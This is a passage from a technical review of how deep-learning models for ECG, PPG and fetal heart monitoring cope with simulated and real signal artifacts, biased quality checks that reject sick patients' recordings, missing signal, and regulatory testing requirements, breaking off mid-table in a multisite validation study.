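A more direct test is to train a network on hospital ECGs and run it on recordings from the device that patients will use. *From wrist to heart* describes a network tested this way, which Sangha (2024) presented in *A multilabel deep learning model*. The researchers converted more than 3 million hospital ECGs into the form of a lead I recording, trained the network on them, and tested it on 24,808 KardiaMobile recordings that cardiologists had annotated.

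The AUROC was 0.95 for early beats from the lower chambers, 0.91 for early beats from the upper chambers, 0.94 for a mild delay between the chambers (first-degree block) and 0.99 for more severe blocks. These high scores on real device recordings show that a network can transfer from hospital to device recordings for rhythm and conduction problems. Measuring how much accuracy it lost in the transfer would require its score on hospital lead I recordings from a similar mix of patients. The recordings that cardiologists annotate may also be more readable than the average recording made at home.

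For detecting a weak heart, AUROCs on simulated and real recordings are close, though the comparison is limited. Khunte and colleagues' noise-adapted network had an AUROC of 0.87 with simulated portable-device noise. *From wrist to heart* reports 0.885 for a different network on ECGs that people recorded at home with an Apple Watch. Only 16 of the 421 people in the watch study had the condition, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.82 to 0.95, and a real loss of several hundredths could easily go unnoticed.

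Similar final scores can also hide a difference between devices. Lee, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Trajectories Reveal Cross-Modality Generalization Gaps in 12-Lead–Trained AI-ECG*, trained models on lead I from hospital ECGs and tracked their scores on hospital and smartwatch recordings during training. The final scores were comparable, but the trajectories diverged substantially. Developers usually decide when to stop training from a validation score. If they validate only on hospital recordings, they may stop at a point that doesn't suit the watch.

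### Eight models, with simulated and real lead loss

Coppola, Fiorini and colleagues (2026), in *An ECG foundation model for zero-shot transfer*, compared their own model, RELAY, with seven published foundation models on both simulated and real recordings. RELAY cuts each recorded lead into short segments and links them in a network, within each lead and between leads at the same moment. It leaves out missing leads and needs no information about which leads are present. During its first stage of training, on 9.2 million hospital ECGs, it received a random selection of leads each time.

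The researchers adapted every model to diagnosis using complete 12-lead ECGs. They then tested the models, without further training, on hospital ECGs from which they had deleted all but one or two leads, and on recordings from two real devices. The first device was a handheld recorder, which produced the 2017 Challenge data. The second was a chest patch worn by 11,000 patients, which produced 58,657 ten-second windows. The table gives the AUROC of four of the eight models. The figures for simulated missing leads are averages over 24 sets of diagnoses.

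| Model | All 12 leads | Lead I only (simulated) | Handheld recorder | Chest patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RELAY | 0.880 | 0.759 | 0.876 | 0.815 |
| ECG-JEPA | 0.892 | 0.747 | 0.808 | 0.704 |
| ECGFounder | 0.890 | 0.663 | 0.806 | 0.632 |
| ST-MEM | 0.876 | 0.527 | 0.499 | 0.671 |

Scores on complete 12-lead ECGs poorly predicted performance on the devices. ECG-CPC had the best 12-lead average, with an AUROC of 0.897, but scored 0.594 on the handheld recorder. The simulation better predicted the ranking on the handheld recorder. RELAY came first and ECG-JEPA second in both, while ST-MEM came last in the simulation and second to last on the recorder. But the simulation understated the gap between the top two models. RELAY led ECG-JEPA by 0.012 in the simulation, 0.068 on the recorder and 0.111 on the patch. Part of the discrepancy between simulation and devices may come from the diagnoses,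 because the device recordings have labels only for rhythms and extra beats.

The ranking also depended on the choice of simulation. When the researchers kept one lead at random instead of always lead I, ECGFounder was the best of the published models, but on the patch recordings it came third among them, behind ECG-JEPA and ST-MEM.

The patch recordings also revealed a problem that deleting leads could not. The patch's electrodes record the heart from an angle that matches none of the 12 standard leads, but all seven published models need to treat each input as a particular standard lead. The researchers therefore treated the patch signal as each standard lead in turn. ST-MEM's AUROC ranged from 0.50 to 0.82 depending on the lead chosen. RELAY's was 0.815 every time because it does not use information about which lead a signal came from.

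The models' thresholds transferred to the devices worse than their rankings did. Coppola and colleagues set each model's threshold to give 90% specificity on 12-lead hospital ECGs, then used the same thresholds on the devices. On the handheld recorder, four of the published models flagged almost every recording as atrial fibrillation, with specificities of 6.2% or less, and the other three detected at most 11% of the cases. RELAY detected 98.7% of the cases, but its specificity was only 41.4%. ECG-JEPA ranked atrial fibrillation cases slightly better than RELAY (AUROC 0.876 against 0.861), yet at the hospital threshold it was no more useful than giving everyone the same answer.

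A simple simulation corrected much of this problem. When the researchers chose the thresholds on hospital ECGs reduced to lead I, the average of ECG-JEPA's sensitivity and specificity for atrial fibrillation rose from about 50% to 79.9%, ahead of RELAY's 73.7%. The simulation reproduced only the absence of the other eleven leads, which had shifted the scores most, and included no device noise.

Simulation is also better for finding out why a model fails. On a device, the number of leads, the position of the electrodes, the hardware and the noise all change at once, so nobody can trace a drop in performance to one of them. With hospital ECGs, the researchers could compare versions of RELAY that differed in a single respect. Filling the missing leads with zeros, in both training and use, lowered the AUROC by 0.056 to 0.064 compared with leaving them out. A zero-filled lead gives the model the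 same input as a detached electrode.

### Training on recordings from daily life

If simulated noise were as good as real noise, developers would gain little from collecting recordings in daily life. Saha, Xu and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence on this in *Pulse-PPG*. They trained a foundation model on PPG from 120 people who wore a smartwatch for up to 100 days, without filtering out any noise. They then trained the same kind of network in the same way on a curated set of clean PPG recordings from 18,210 hospital patients. To compare the two, they froze both networks and trained only a simple formula on their outputs for each of 11 tasks.

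The network trained on recordings from daily life did better on 10 of the 11 tasks. Its F1 score was 0.12 higher for recognizing physical activity in daily life and 0.08 higher for recognizing stress in daily life. It was also 0.10 higher for detecting high blood pressure from clean clinic recordings, where robustness to noise should matter little. The exception was sleep disturbance. The participants had worn the watch only while awake, so the training data included no pulse recordings from sleep.

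Factors other than noise could also explain the result. The daily-life set contained about 55,000 hours of signal and the hospital set about 12,600. The daily-life participants came from the general population, as did many of the people in the test sets, while the hospital patients were ill. When Saha and colleagues repeated the experiment with an older training method called PaPaGei, daily-life recordings gave better results on only 6 of 11 tasks, so the benefit depends on a method that can learn from noisy signals. PaPaGei relies on measurements of the pulse's exact shape, which noise makes unreliable.

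The study also lacks the most important comparison for this question, because neither training set included clean recordings with simulated noise. Saha and colleagues showed that real noisy recordings are better for training than clean ones, which nearly everyone in the dispute already expected. A third network, trained on the hospital recordings with artifacts added, would have shown how much of that gap simulation can close.

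Saha and colleagues give a reason to expect that some gap between results on simulated and real artifacts would remain. They regard noise as a source of information, because running and typing produce different artifacts, which a network can use to recognize what the wearer is doing. Added noise is unrelated to the patient's state, so a network trained with it learns to ignore artifacts, whereas a network trained on real noise can learn to use them. This helps in recognizing activity but is a risk in diagnosis, as with the autism classifiers that had probably relied on eye blinks.

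In their stress results, the same network with frozen weights distinguished stress from other states with an AUROC of 0.97 in a laboratory study but 0.57 on the smartwatch recordings from daily life. Noise is probably not the only cause of this gap. The laboratory researchers knew when they were putting people under stress, whereas people in daily life reported it themselves, often some time after the body had recovered. Simulated artifacts do not reproduce unreliable labels, so a poor score on real recordings can come from the model or from the labels.

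### A test that answers both sides

A good test uses simulated artifacts to find what makes a model fail and real recordings to measure how often that happens. Six steps address most of the objections.

1. **Split by patient.** Assign each patient to training, validation or testing before adding any noise. Otherwise the same heartbeat can appear in training at 24 dB and in the test at 0 dB. Overlapping windows, like those that Kalpande and colleagues used, must also stay on the same side of the split.

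2. **Keep whole noise types and devices out of training.** A model that trained on baseline wander and muscle noise should face electrode motion in the test, and it should face recordings from at least one device it has never met. Taking a different ten seconds from the same noise recording is not enough. Lim and colleagues' use of compression artifacts from different patients is a better example.

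3. **Vary the type, severity, duration and number of channels separately.** A reasonable set might contain four types of artifact, six SNRs from 24 to −6 dB, three durations (one second, half the recording and all of it) and three patterns of affected channels, including the leads that one loose electrode would spoil. That makes 216 conditions. The researchers should state how they calculated the SNR, and they should add movement noise to recordings with a raised heart rate as well as to resting ones.

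4. **Hold the operating threshold fixed.** Choose it on the validation recordings and use it in every condition. Coppola and colleagues' results show why: a model can keep a good AUROC on a new device and still flag everyone.

5. **Report the worst condition and the rate of withheld results.** An average would give ST-MEM an AUROC of 0.67 on the chest patch and hide the lead position at which it was guessing. The worst of many conditions is partly bad luck, though. With 50 sick patients and a true sensitivity of 90%, the lowest of 216 estimates could come out below 80% by chance, so researchers should repeat that condition with fresh noise before they report it. They should also give the share of recordings without a result in each condition, because a model can look robust by rejecting whatever is difficult. A Taiwanese study of home ECGs, listed in FindATrial's *Home based heart check using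 single lead ECG*, planned to exclude recordings of insufficient quality. Its accuracy figures will be hard to interpret without the number excluded.

6. **Repeat the test on naturally noisy recordings, with labels from a simultaneous reference.** While a patient wears the device and moves about, a second, more reliable device records the same heartbeats, for example a chest ECG alongside a wrist PPG. Clinicians label the reference without seeing the noisy signal, and the researchers keep the recordings that nobody could have read from the device alone.

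Step 6 specifies "simultaneous" because a patient's rhythm can change between recordings. In *Comparative analysis of 6-lead and single-lead consumer-grade electrocardiograms*, 194 patients at an arrhythmia clinic had a 12-lead ECG at the same time as a recording from a six-lead handheld device, then made a single-lead recording afterward. If the single-lead recording disagrees with the 12-lead ECG, the device may be wrong, or the rhythm may have changed in between.

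A simultaneous reference has limits too. A person running on a treadmill can wear a chest ECG, but that ECG will also contain artifacts, and wearing a second device may make the person move less than usual. Clinicians also disagree about poor signals. *Point-of-care screening for heart failure with reduced ejection fraction using artificial intelligence* checked the quality classifier for an ECG-recording stethoscope against the vote of three cardiologists. A vote of three cardiologists would also suit the labels in step 6, along with a report of how often they disagreed.

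### Comparing the rankings

The dispute is partly about what simulated tests are for. A developer choosing between two models needs the simulation only to rank them correctly, but a hospital that wants to know how many patients a model will miss needs an accurate estimate of the miss rate. Running the same models on simulated and real noise could settle whether simulation ranks them correctly, but few studies have done this.

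Studies that compare simulated artifacts with real recordings give mixed answers. Coppola and colleagues' simulation of lead loss correctly identified the two models that did best on the handheld recorder but understated the gap between them. Banville and colleagues' simulation of bad EEG channels was more misleading, because it favored a training method that worsened performance on recordings from people's homes. Real recordings can also mislead when they come from a device other than the one the model will be used with, as happened with the PPG quality checkers that Zhao, Kaisti and colleagues tested in 2025.

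A decisive study would compare more models, perhaps twenty, including some trained on clean recordings, some on simulated noise and some on recordings from daily life. It would use the same diagnosis and the same kind of label in both tests, which Coppola and colleagues could not do. It would then calculate the rank correlation between the models' order on simulated artifacts and their order on real recordings, which is 1 if the orders are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. More models are needed because, with only eight, a correlation must exceed about 0.74 to be unlikely to arise by chance.

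Researchers should calculate the correlation between simulated and real performance separately for each type of fault. Missing leads are easy to simulate because deleting a lead removes the same information that the device fails to record. Movement is much harder to simulate because it changes the noise, the signal and the heart rate together. On present evidence, simulated lead loss is a fair way to discard weak models and choose a provisional threshold, and a good score with simulated movement is a reason to start testing the model on real recordings.

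## Whether rejected and missing signals hide sick patients

If artifacts affect sick and healthy people equally, discarding bad signal only reduces coverage. But if a system discards sick people's recordings more often, its published accuracy can be high even while it misses many of the patients it was built to find.

Many researchers treat bad signal as a nuisance to remove. *A Novel end-to-end Digital Health System Using Deep Learning-based ECG Analysis* (2026) describes a noise detector that is 99.05% accurate and flags noisy ECG segments for exclusion or manual review. *Robust and Generalizable Atrial Fibrillation Detection from ECG Using Time-Frequency Fusion* (2026) applies a quality check so that noisy segments do not mislead the network. According to the review *Atrial fibrillation monitoring with wrist-worn photoplethysmography-based wearables*, excluding noisy data can improve detection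 accuracy. Other researchers think that bad or missing signal can be evidence about the patient, and that discarding it can remove signs of disease from the data.

Quality checks can reject sick patients' recordings for two reasons, which need different remedies. A check can mistake an abnormal but readable heartbeat for noise, which a better check would fix. Illness can also make a recording unreadable, for example because the patient is trembling or restless, and then even a perfect check would reject more recordings from sick people than from healthy ones.

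A noise detector can have high overall accuracy and still reject many segments that show disease. Suppose atrial fibrillation appears in 2% of all segments and the detector wrongly rejects a third of those. This adds only about 0.7 percentage points to its error rate, so a detector that is 99% accurate could still make these errors.

### Why an abnormal rhythm can look like noise

Many quality scores are higher when heartbeats resemble one another in shape and spacing. In atrial fibrillation the spacing is irregular, and successive intervals might be 0.62, 0.95, 0.71 and 1.10 seconds. The shape of the PPG pulse also varies, because the heart has more time to fill before some beats than others and so pumps a different amount of blood each time. In *Robust Assessment of Photoplethysmogram Signal Quality in the Presence of Atrial Fibrillation*, Pereira, Gadhoumi and colleagues (2018) tested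 several published quality algorithms on PPG recordings with atrial fibrillation and showed that this variation limits them.

*Cepstral Analysis for Scoring the Quality of Electrocardiograms for Heart Rate Variability* scores recordings from the 2017 Challenge by how regularly the ECG repeats itself. Most normal recordings scored above 50%, while most recordings with atrial fibrillation and most noisy ones scored below 40%. The best cutoff, 47%, therefore groups atrial fibrillation with noise. This suits the score's purpose, because atrial fibrillation makes a recording unsuitable for analyzing heart rate variability. In a screening program for atrial fibrillation, however, the same cutoff would reject most of the people who have the condition.

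*Normal ranges for fetal electrocardiogram values for the healthy fetus* judges signal quality by how well the waveforms correlate, and acknowledges that this method will probably misclassify some arrhythmias as poor signal. These errors do not affect its other measurements, which it takes only during normal rhythm. The diabetes app in *SweetDeep* also removes heartbeats with unusual intervals, including unusual QT intervals (from the start of the QRS complex to the end of the T wave). The app then uses the QT interval to look for diabetes, so the filter could remove some of the evidence of the disease.

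The same error can have more serious results in filters that silence false alarms in intensive care. *Detection of false arrhythmia alarms* (2016) reports that an early version of one filter would have silenced 31% of genuine alarms for ventricular tachycardia. Adding a measure of the direction of the QRS spikes reduced that to 19%, but the filter then caught only 69% of false alarms, down from 95%.

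### A quality classifier tested by diagnosis

Few studies report how often a quality check accepts ECGs with each diagnosis. *Wearable ECG Quality Assessment* (Mao, Weisbjerg and Puthusserypady, 2026) does so for a classifier that converts ten seconds of ECG into a scalogram and uses a pretrained image network to label it clean or noisy. The researchers ran it on two large collections of hospital ECGs, the Chapman-Shaoxing and Ningbo databases. They describe the Chapman-Shaoxing ECGs as clean, so an ideal check would accept nearly all of them, but they do not describe the Ningbo ECGs that way.

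| Diagnosis | Database | ECGs | Accepted as clean | Rejected per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow but otherwise normal rhythm | Chapman-Shaoxing | 3,889 | 92.7% | 73 |
| Normal rhythm | Chapman-Shaoxing | 1,826 | 91.0% | 90 |
| Atrial fibrillation | Chapman-Shaoxing | 1,780 | 65.8% | 342 |
| Supraventricular tachycardia | Chapman-Shaoxing | 587 | 58.8% | 412 |
| Normal rhythm | Ningbo | 6,058 | 90.6% | 94 |
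| Paced beats | Ningbo | 265 | 57.7% | 423 |
| The 59 rarest abnormal types | Ningbo | 1,445 | 51.2% | 488 |

The classifier rejected 90 of 1,000 ECGs with normal rhythm and 342 of 1,000 with atrial fibrillation. Unusual wave shapes raised the rejection rate, but a slow heart rate alone did not. The classifier accepted only half of the rarest abnormal types in the Ningbo database.

This bias would lower the sensitivity of any detector placed after the check. A detector that finds 95% of the atrial fibrillation in accepted recordings would find 0.658 × 0.95, or about 63%, of all cases. Repeating the recording would help less than it does when an electrode is loose, because a patient who is always in atrial fibrillation will produce the same irregular trace again.

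A rejection would also be informative. If 50 of 1,000 people have atrial fibrillation, the check rejects about 17 of them and about 86 of the other 950. About 17% of the people without a result then have atrial fibrillation, compared with 5% of everyone tested. Real noise would weaken this contrast. If it also spoiled a fifth of all recordings regardless of rhythm, the 17% would fall to about 8%.

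The 34% rejection rate may not be typical, for several reasons. The researchers had no expert labels for their 40,000 training ECGs, so they generated labels with decision rules and template matching. A network trained on these labels will tend to reproduce their bias toward similar beats, although the researchers had adjusted the method to work better on atrial fibrillation. Some of the supposedly clean ECGs may also have been noisy.

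The classifier did better on ECGs from the wearable chest device that recorded its training data. Two cardiologists had labeled 1,602 ECGs from this device, 747 of them as atrial fibrillation. The classifier wrongly rejected 128 of the 1,381 readable ones. Even if all 128 showed atrial fibrillation, it would have rejected 17% of the atrial fibrillation cases, half the rate on the Chapman-Shaoxing ECGs. The bias therefore seems to depend heavily on the device and the patients. Mao and colleagues attribute the poor results on conduction blocks and ST changes to the absence of patients with these conditions from the training data. That cannot explain the result for atrial fibrillation, because 21 of the 24 people in the training data had it.

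*ECG signal quality during arrhythmia and its application to false alarm reduction* (2013) found a similar problem with a larger set of expert labels. Its classifier was developed with more than 33,000 hand-graded segments and 12,000 spoiled with stress-test noise. Accuracy reached 99% for normal rhythm and at most 95% for arrhythmias, with large differences between rhythms. The study recommends a separate quality classifier for each rhythm. This is practical for checking an intensive-care alarm, because the alarm already specifies a suspected rhythm, but harder in screening, where the rhythm is not yet known. *Global-key region collaborative noise-aware for electrocardiogram signal quality assessment* also concludes that earlier machine-learning quality checks often perform poorly on atrial fibrillation and ventricular arrhythmias.

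### Quality checks built for atrial fibrillation

Researchers who regard bad signal as a nuisance can reply that developers should train the signal-quality check on arrhythmias. Pereira, Gadhoumi and colleagues did this for PPG after showing the limits of older algorithms. Their classifier took 40 measurements from each 30-second segment and was 94% accurate on recordings from stroke patients in intensive care. In *Deep learning approaches for plethysmography signal quality assessment*, Pereira, Ding and colleagues (2019) trained deep networks on 78,278 segments from 3,764 hospital patients. The best network was 98.5% accurate on 2,683 segments from 13 stroke patients. It misjudged about 40 segments, so it rejected at most about 40 good ones. This is strong evidence that a network can learn to tell an irregular pulse from noise, but it comes from only 13 people in hospital beds.

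In a harder setting, Zhao, Lahdenoja and colleagues at the University of Turku recorded wrist PPG and ECG together for up to 24 hours in 49 heart patients, 14 of whom had atrial fibrillation (*Assessing the impact of signal quality on heart rate detection*, 2026). Annotators marked all 1,009 hours of PPG as good or bad by hand, and could count irregular waveforms as good if the peaks were identifiable.

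These labels help to separate the two problems because people, rather than a similarity score, judged how much of the signal was bad. In the test recordings, 49.9% of the signal was bad in atrial fibrillation and 39.8% in normal rhythm. In the training recordings, the figures were 37.4% and 46.0%, and in both sets combined they were 42.0% and 42.4%. Atrial fibrillation did not make the PPG less readable in these patients, so a check that rejects it more often is wrongly rejecting readable signal. However, only 14 patients were in atrial fibrillation, so a moderate difference could have gone unnoticed.

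The team's automatic quality scores were still slightly weaker on atrial fibrillation. The average AUROC for telling good signal from bad, across seven types of model trained on both rhythms, was 0.954 in normal rhythm and 0.929 in atrial fibrillation. When the researchers trained the models on intensive-care recordings from another hospital, the averages fell to 0.882 and 0.804. Moving to new data widened the gap between the rhythms, much as it seems to have done for the Danish classifier.

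To improve heart-rate estimates, the researchers in the Turku study also added a filter that removes beats when the intervals between them vary too much. The filter halved the average heart-rate error in atrial fibrillation, from 23.9 to 12.0 beats per minute. With both the filter and the quality check applied, far fewer atrial fibrillation samples remained, and keeping the average error below 5 beats per minute left only 35% to 45% of the signal. That loss may be acceptable for a heart-rate display, but the filter removes the irregularity that an atrial fibrillation detector needs.

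*Task- and Metric-Specific Signal Quality Indices for Medical Time Series* (Haidamous and Hoog Antink, 2026) defines a good signal as one on which a particular model gives a stable answer, and does not compare beats. The method adds faint noise to the recording at 25 dB, tries several frequency bands to find the most harmful one, and rejects the recording if the model's diagnosis changes. In long ECG recordings from patients with atrial fibrillation, a diagnostic network was right on 98.1% of the segments that the method accepted and 61.2% of those it rejected. The difference was only 2.3 percentage points for a check based on conventional quality measures. On PPG, the diagnostic model was 3.8 points less accurate on the segments that the conventional check accepted than on those it rejected.

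Conventional checks can therefore discard a lot of signal for almost no gain in accuracy. However, a method that rejects unstable predictions will tend to reject borderline patients, whose scores are close to the threshold, and some of them will have early disease. Haidamous and Hoog Antink do not report how many of the rejected segments were atrial fibrillation and how many were normal rhythm.

### What validation studies leave out

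Critics of PPG research say that many studies discard difficult signal before measuring accuracy. Pereira, Ding and colleagues say this is a particular problem when the aim is to catch more episodes of intermittent atrial fibrillation, because an episode in a discarded stretch counts as neither a success nor a miss. One example is the smartwatch accuracy figure that covered only about 9% of the time the watch was worn. *The 2023 wearable photoplethysmography roadmap* recommends weighting signal by its quality instead of excluding it, so that a few good seconds in a noisy recording can still reveal atrial fibrillation.

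ECG studies have the same weakness. *Identification of Transient Noise to Reduce False Detections* notes that the 2013 study of rhythm-specific quality left segments with brief noise out of its results because the annotators would probably have disagreed about them. A quality check is most likely to make errors on those segments.

The labels can also make the bias impossible to measure. The wearable ECG collection in *A New Entropy-Based Atrial Fibrillation Detection Method for Scanning Wearable ECG Recordings* contains 227 hours of signal, of which 35 are labeled "atrial fibrillation", 120 "non-AF" and 72 "noisy". The noisy hours have no rhythm label. If atrial fibrillation is as common in them as in the rest, they contain about 16 hours of it, but the true figure could be much higher or lower.

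### Missing fetal signal and oxygen deprivation

Informative missingness means that the absence of data is related to the patient's condition, as in Che and colleagues' intensive-care records. Illness may cause the gap, the gap may keep staff from noticing the illness, or something else may cause both.

Karmakar, Mendis and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of missing electronic fetal monitoring signals on perinatal asphyxia*, looked for a relation between missing signal and perinatal asphyxia, a dangerous lack of oxygen around the time of birth. They examined the last 60 minutes of CTG recordings from 32,242 births at a hospital in Melbourne. They counted missing signal as high if the fetal heart rate was absent for more than 30% of that time or coincided with the mother's for more than 1%. By this definition, 5,989 recordings (18.6%) had high missing signal.

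Asphyxia occurred in 3.16% of the births with high missing signal and 2.56% of the others. The odds of asphyxia (the number of babies with it divided by the number without it) were therefore 1.24 times as high in the first group. After adjustment for recorded differences between the groups, this ratio rose to 1.47, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.19 to 1.81. The increase makes sense because more of the women with high missing signal had no known risk factors (48% against 41%), so they should have had fewer cases. The odds also rose with the amount of missing signal, and were 2.2 times as high in the fifth of recordings with the most as in the fifth with the least.

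The researchers found an association in the same direction in a Czech collection of 552 births, where dropout above 30% had an odds ratio of 2.30 (confidence interval 1.08 to 4.91). That estimate is based on 41 cases.

The study cannot establish why the two go together. Karmakar and colleagues suggest that lasting dropout may be an early sign of a fetus in trouble, and they are investigating this in sheep. They also note that standard monitors smooth the trace, so staff may not realize how much signal is missing. The births with high missing signal included far fewer cesareans (4.7% against 14.2%) and more deliveries by forceps or vacuum. Staff may have missed reasons to operate because they couldn't read the trace. Or the type of delivery may have affected how much signal was missing, because many women who have a cesarean never reach the pushing stage, when movement probably disturbs the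 sensor most. Karmakar and colleagues call their findings hypothesis-generating and do not want staff to act on dropout alone.

Missing signal would be a poor test by itself. An alert for every recording with high missing signal would catch 189 of the 860 cases of asphyxia, or 22%, but would also go off in 18% of healthy births. The result matters more for how developers build models. According to Karmakar and colleagues, earlier studies discarded up to 35% of recordings before training because of poor signal. Discarding the high-missing recordings in Melbourne would have removed those 189 asphyxia cases. Even this study excluded recordings with more than 90% dropout, so its results don't cover babies whose monitors recorded almost nothing.

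### When the gaps have other causes

A model that learns from gaps can fail when the gaps have a different cause. In an invented example, 5% of patients at one hospital are sick, and gaps occur in 30% of the sick patients and 10% of the healthy ones. Among 1,000 patients, 15 sick and 95 healthy people have gaps, so the model learns that a gap means a risk of about 14%. A second hospital has the same share of sick patients but uses portable monitors that lose contact whenever people walk, and 40% of its patients have gaps whether they are sick or not. A gap there means a risk of only 5%, but the model still assigns 14%. If the alert threshold is 10%, gaps alone cause 380 false alerts per 1,000 patients at the second hospital, compared with 95 at the first.

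Real devices differ in this way. *FHRFormer* describes a wearable fetal heart rate monitor that lets mothers move about during labor, but the movement displaces the sensor and interrupts the signal. A model trained in Melbourne could classify interruptions caused by a healthy woman walking as signs of danger.

Hardware design can also cause gaps. *Assessing Electrocardiogram and Respiratory Signal Quality of a Wearable Device (SensEcho)* found a larger share of women in the groups of recordings with poorer ECG quality, and suggests that the hardware may be responsible. If so, a model that had learned to associate poor signal with illness would overestimate risk for women who wear this device.

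There is little evidence on how often such a model fails. The plain missingness mask failed in Che and colleagues' hand-gesture experiment, which is a reason for concern. In the Czech births, however, the relation between dropout and asphyxia held in a second country. Developers can test a model by training a second one on the mask alone, with every measured value removed. If the second model predicts the outcome nearly as well as the full model, the full model probably depends on the gaps, and developers should find out what causes them before using it elsewhere.

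### Evidence that would settle the dispute

Researchers need to publish the acceptance rate for each diagnosis, as Mao and colleagues did, and the sensitivity when every rejected sick patient counts as a miss. They also need to report what happened to the people whose recordings the system rejected. Most studies omit these results.

The first requires recordings with separate labels for rhythm and quality, such as the ECGs recorded during surgery in *VitalDB Arrhythmia Database*. Its annotators could mark a segment as atrial fibrillation and also flag its signal quality as bad. They used the label "noise" only for segments in which they could not find the QRS complexes. A developer can therefore calculate how often a quality check rejects atrial fibrillation that a doctor can still read. For segments labeled "noise", a developer can determine the rhythm only from a second device that was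 recording at the same time.

To measure the outcomes, researchers would follow up everyone without a result and a random sample of people with one. Both groups would get a standard 12-lead ECG or a longer recording, and the researchers would compare how common the disease is in each. They would need about 430 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 5% and 10%, which is feasible for a screening program that already tests thousands.

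If disease is equally common among patients with accepted and rejected recordings, and the quality check accepts recordings equally often for every diagnosis, developers can safely treat bad signal as a nuisance. If the check rejects readable recordings of sick patients, they should retrain it. If it rejects only unreadable recordings but the rejected group is still sicker, a missing result is a warning sign, and the patient needs another test.

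## What evidence clinical use should require

The best-documented deaths linked to an unnoticed artifact involved ordinary CTG monitors with conventional signal processing, not deep learning. In the cases Kiely and colleagues reviewed, the mother's heart rate had probably been mistaken for the baby's. These cases matter for deep-learning models because they show how a device can fail after it has passed its tests and reached the delivery room.

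According to *Approaches to Preventing Intrapartum Fetal Injury*, a fetal heart monitor may pick up an artery in the mother's abdomen or pelvis instead of the fetal heart. Older monitors often left a break in the trace when this happened, which staff could have noticed. Better signal processing lets newer monitors pass smoothly from one heart to the other, which removes that clue. In 14 of the 47 cases, the fetus had died before monitoring began, and the monitor still showed a heart rate.

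Manufacturers refined the coincidence warning, which some staff overlooked, after a 2009 recall of Philips fetal monitors that led to corrections rather than withdrawal from the market. But in 16 of the 117 reports the manufacturer noted that staff should have switched the feature on, and in 10 that they should have responded better to its alarms. In one case the obstetricians said they had not read the manual and did not understand the warning. A quality check that works perfectly in a laboratory can still fail this way, so testing the software alone is not enough.

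Such cases are probably overrepresented in the reports, because people are more likely to report confusing deaths. Kiely and colleagues cite an earlier study that found five unexpected bad outcomes from this kind of error in about 10,000 deliveries. At that rate, a trial of 1,000 births would have a 61% chance of including none, and a trial would need about 6,000 births to have a 95% chance of including at least one.

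### What the rules ask for

The American standard EC57 covers software that detects heart rhythms and measures the ST segment, and the international standard IEC 60601-2-47 covers portable ECG recorders. Both direct manufacturers to run their software on a fixed list of annotated databases, which includes the noise stress test recordings. They specify how to run the test and report the scores, but do not set a minimum score.

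The named test only scores whether a program finds heartbeats under electrode-motion noise, so it is of little use for evaluating a network that estimates from an ECG how well the heart pumps. Neither standard covers artifacts in the EEG or the CTG.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance on AI-enabled devices in January 2025. It recommends that manufacturers assess, as far as the risk warrants, how robust a model is to "reasonably foreseeable changes in input data". The recommendations are not binding, apply to every kind of signal, and do not specify a noise level, noise recording or pass mark. The guidance mentions random noise only as an example of something image classifiers may be sensitive to.

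The draft is more specific about which recordings a test should include:

- Developers should describe the conditions of recording, including whether patients were walking, resting or standing.
- They should process test data only in ways that match real use, and justify how they treat missing data. A developer who removes noisy recordings from the test set would have to show that the finished device removes them too.
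- Test data should generally come from sites that did not supply training data, and three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate.

The FDA warns that a quality check may discard cases that are hard to classify rather than poor in quality, and illustrates this with two hypothetical phone apps for skin disease. Both use the same diagnostic model, but app A rejects more photographs than app B and so appears more accurate. The FDA recommends reporting the share of rejected cases and repeating the analysis as if the model had got every one of them wrong. This worst-case analysis would reveal the problem with a check like the one Mao and colleagues tested, which rejected a third of the ECGs with atrial fibrillation in one database.

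The guidance was still a draft in the autumn of 2026. The FDA had earlier put it on its B-list, for documents it finishes if resources permit, but in October 2026 it moved the guidance to its top priorities for the coming year (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). Final guidance on pulse oximeters is on the second-tier list. The FDA (2026) has also asked for comments on how to evaluate and monitor devices that use generative AI. These could include systems like DeepArrhythmia, which combines a language model with ECG tools.

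The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is binding but less specific. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy and robustness and to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. These systems include AI in medical devices that need an outside body's approval. The article specifies no test and leaves the details to technical standards and benchmarks. The original text applied these duties to medical devices from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay to as late as August 2028.

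A manufacturer of heartbeat detectors must run a precise, decades-old test, while a manufacturer of a network that diagnoses heart failure from the same ECG can choose its own test. This flexibility is defensible because no single noise recording suits every device, but it lets two products both count as robust after tests of very different difficulty.

### A cleared device at four health systems

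Carter, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Multisite, External Validation of an AI-Enabled ECG Algorithm*, tested a product that the FDA later cleared for sale, based partly on this study. The device reads a 12-lead ECG and reports whether the patient probably has a weak heart, the condition that Khunte and colleagues' networks detect. Doctors see only a yes or a no, because US rules for this type of device don't currently allow a continuous score. The device's performance at its fixed threshold therefore matters more to patients than its AUROC.

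The researchers collected 16,000 records from four US health systems that had not contributed training data for the algorithm. Each record paired one patient's ECG with an ultrasound scan made within 30 days. They fixed the algorithm and its threshold beforehand. To succeed, the algorithm had to achieve 95% confidence intervals above 80% for both sensitivity and specificity.

The device met the condition. Among the 13,960 patients whose ECGs it accepted, 1,096 had a weak heart. Its AUROC was 0.92, its sensitivity 84.5% and its specificity 83.6%. Of the patients it flagged, 30.5% had a weak heart, compared with 1.6% of those it cleared.

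It rejected the other 2,040 ECGs, or 12.8%. Most of them (1,719) failed because of the hospital ECG machine's setting for filtering out high frequencies, which hospitals use partly to suppress muscle noise. The remaining 321, 2% of all the ECGs, failed because of noise, missing leads or other reasons, which Carter and colleagues do not count separately. A common method of cleaning the signal therefore caused more than five times as many rejections as all other causes combined.

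Each of the four health systems was to supply up to 4,000 records, and the total of 16,000 implies that each supplied the maximum. Readers can therefore calculate the rejection rate for each system.

| Health system | ECGs accepted | ECGs rejected | Share rejected | Weak heart among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beth Israel Deaconess, Boston | 3,968 | 32 | 0.8% | 9.7% |
| Monument Health, South Dakota | 3,873 | 127 | 3.2% | 8.3% |
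| University of Utah | 3,402 | 598 | 15.0% | 7.1% |
| Montefiore, New York | 2,717 | 1,283 | 32.1% | 5.6% |

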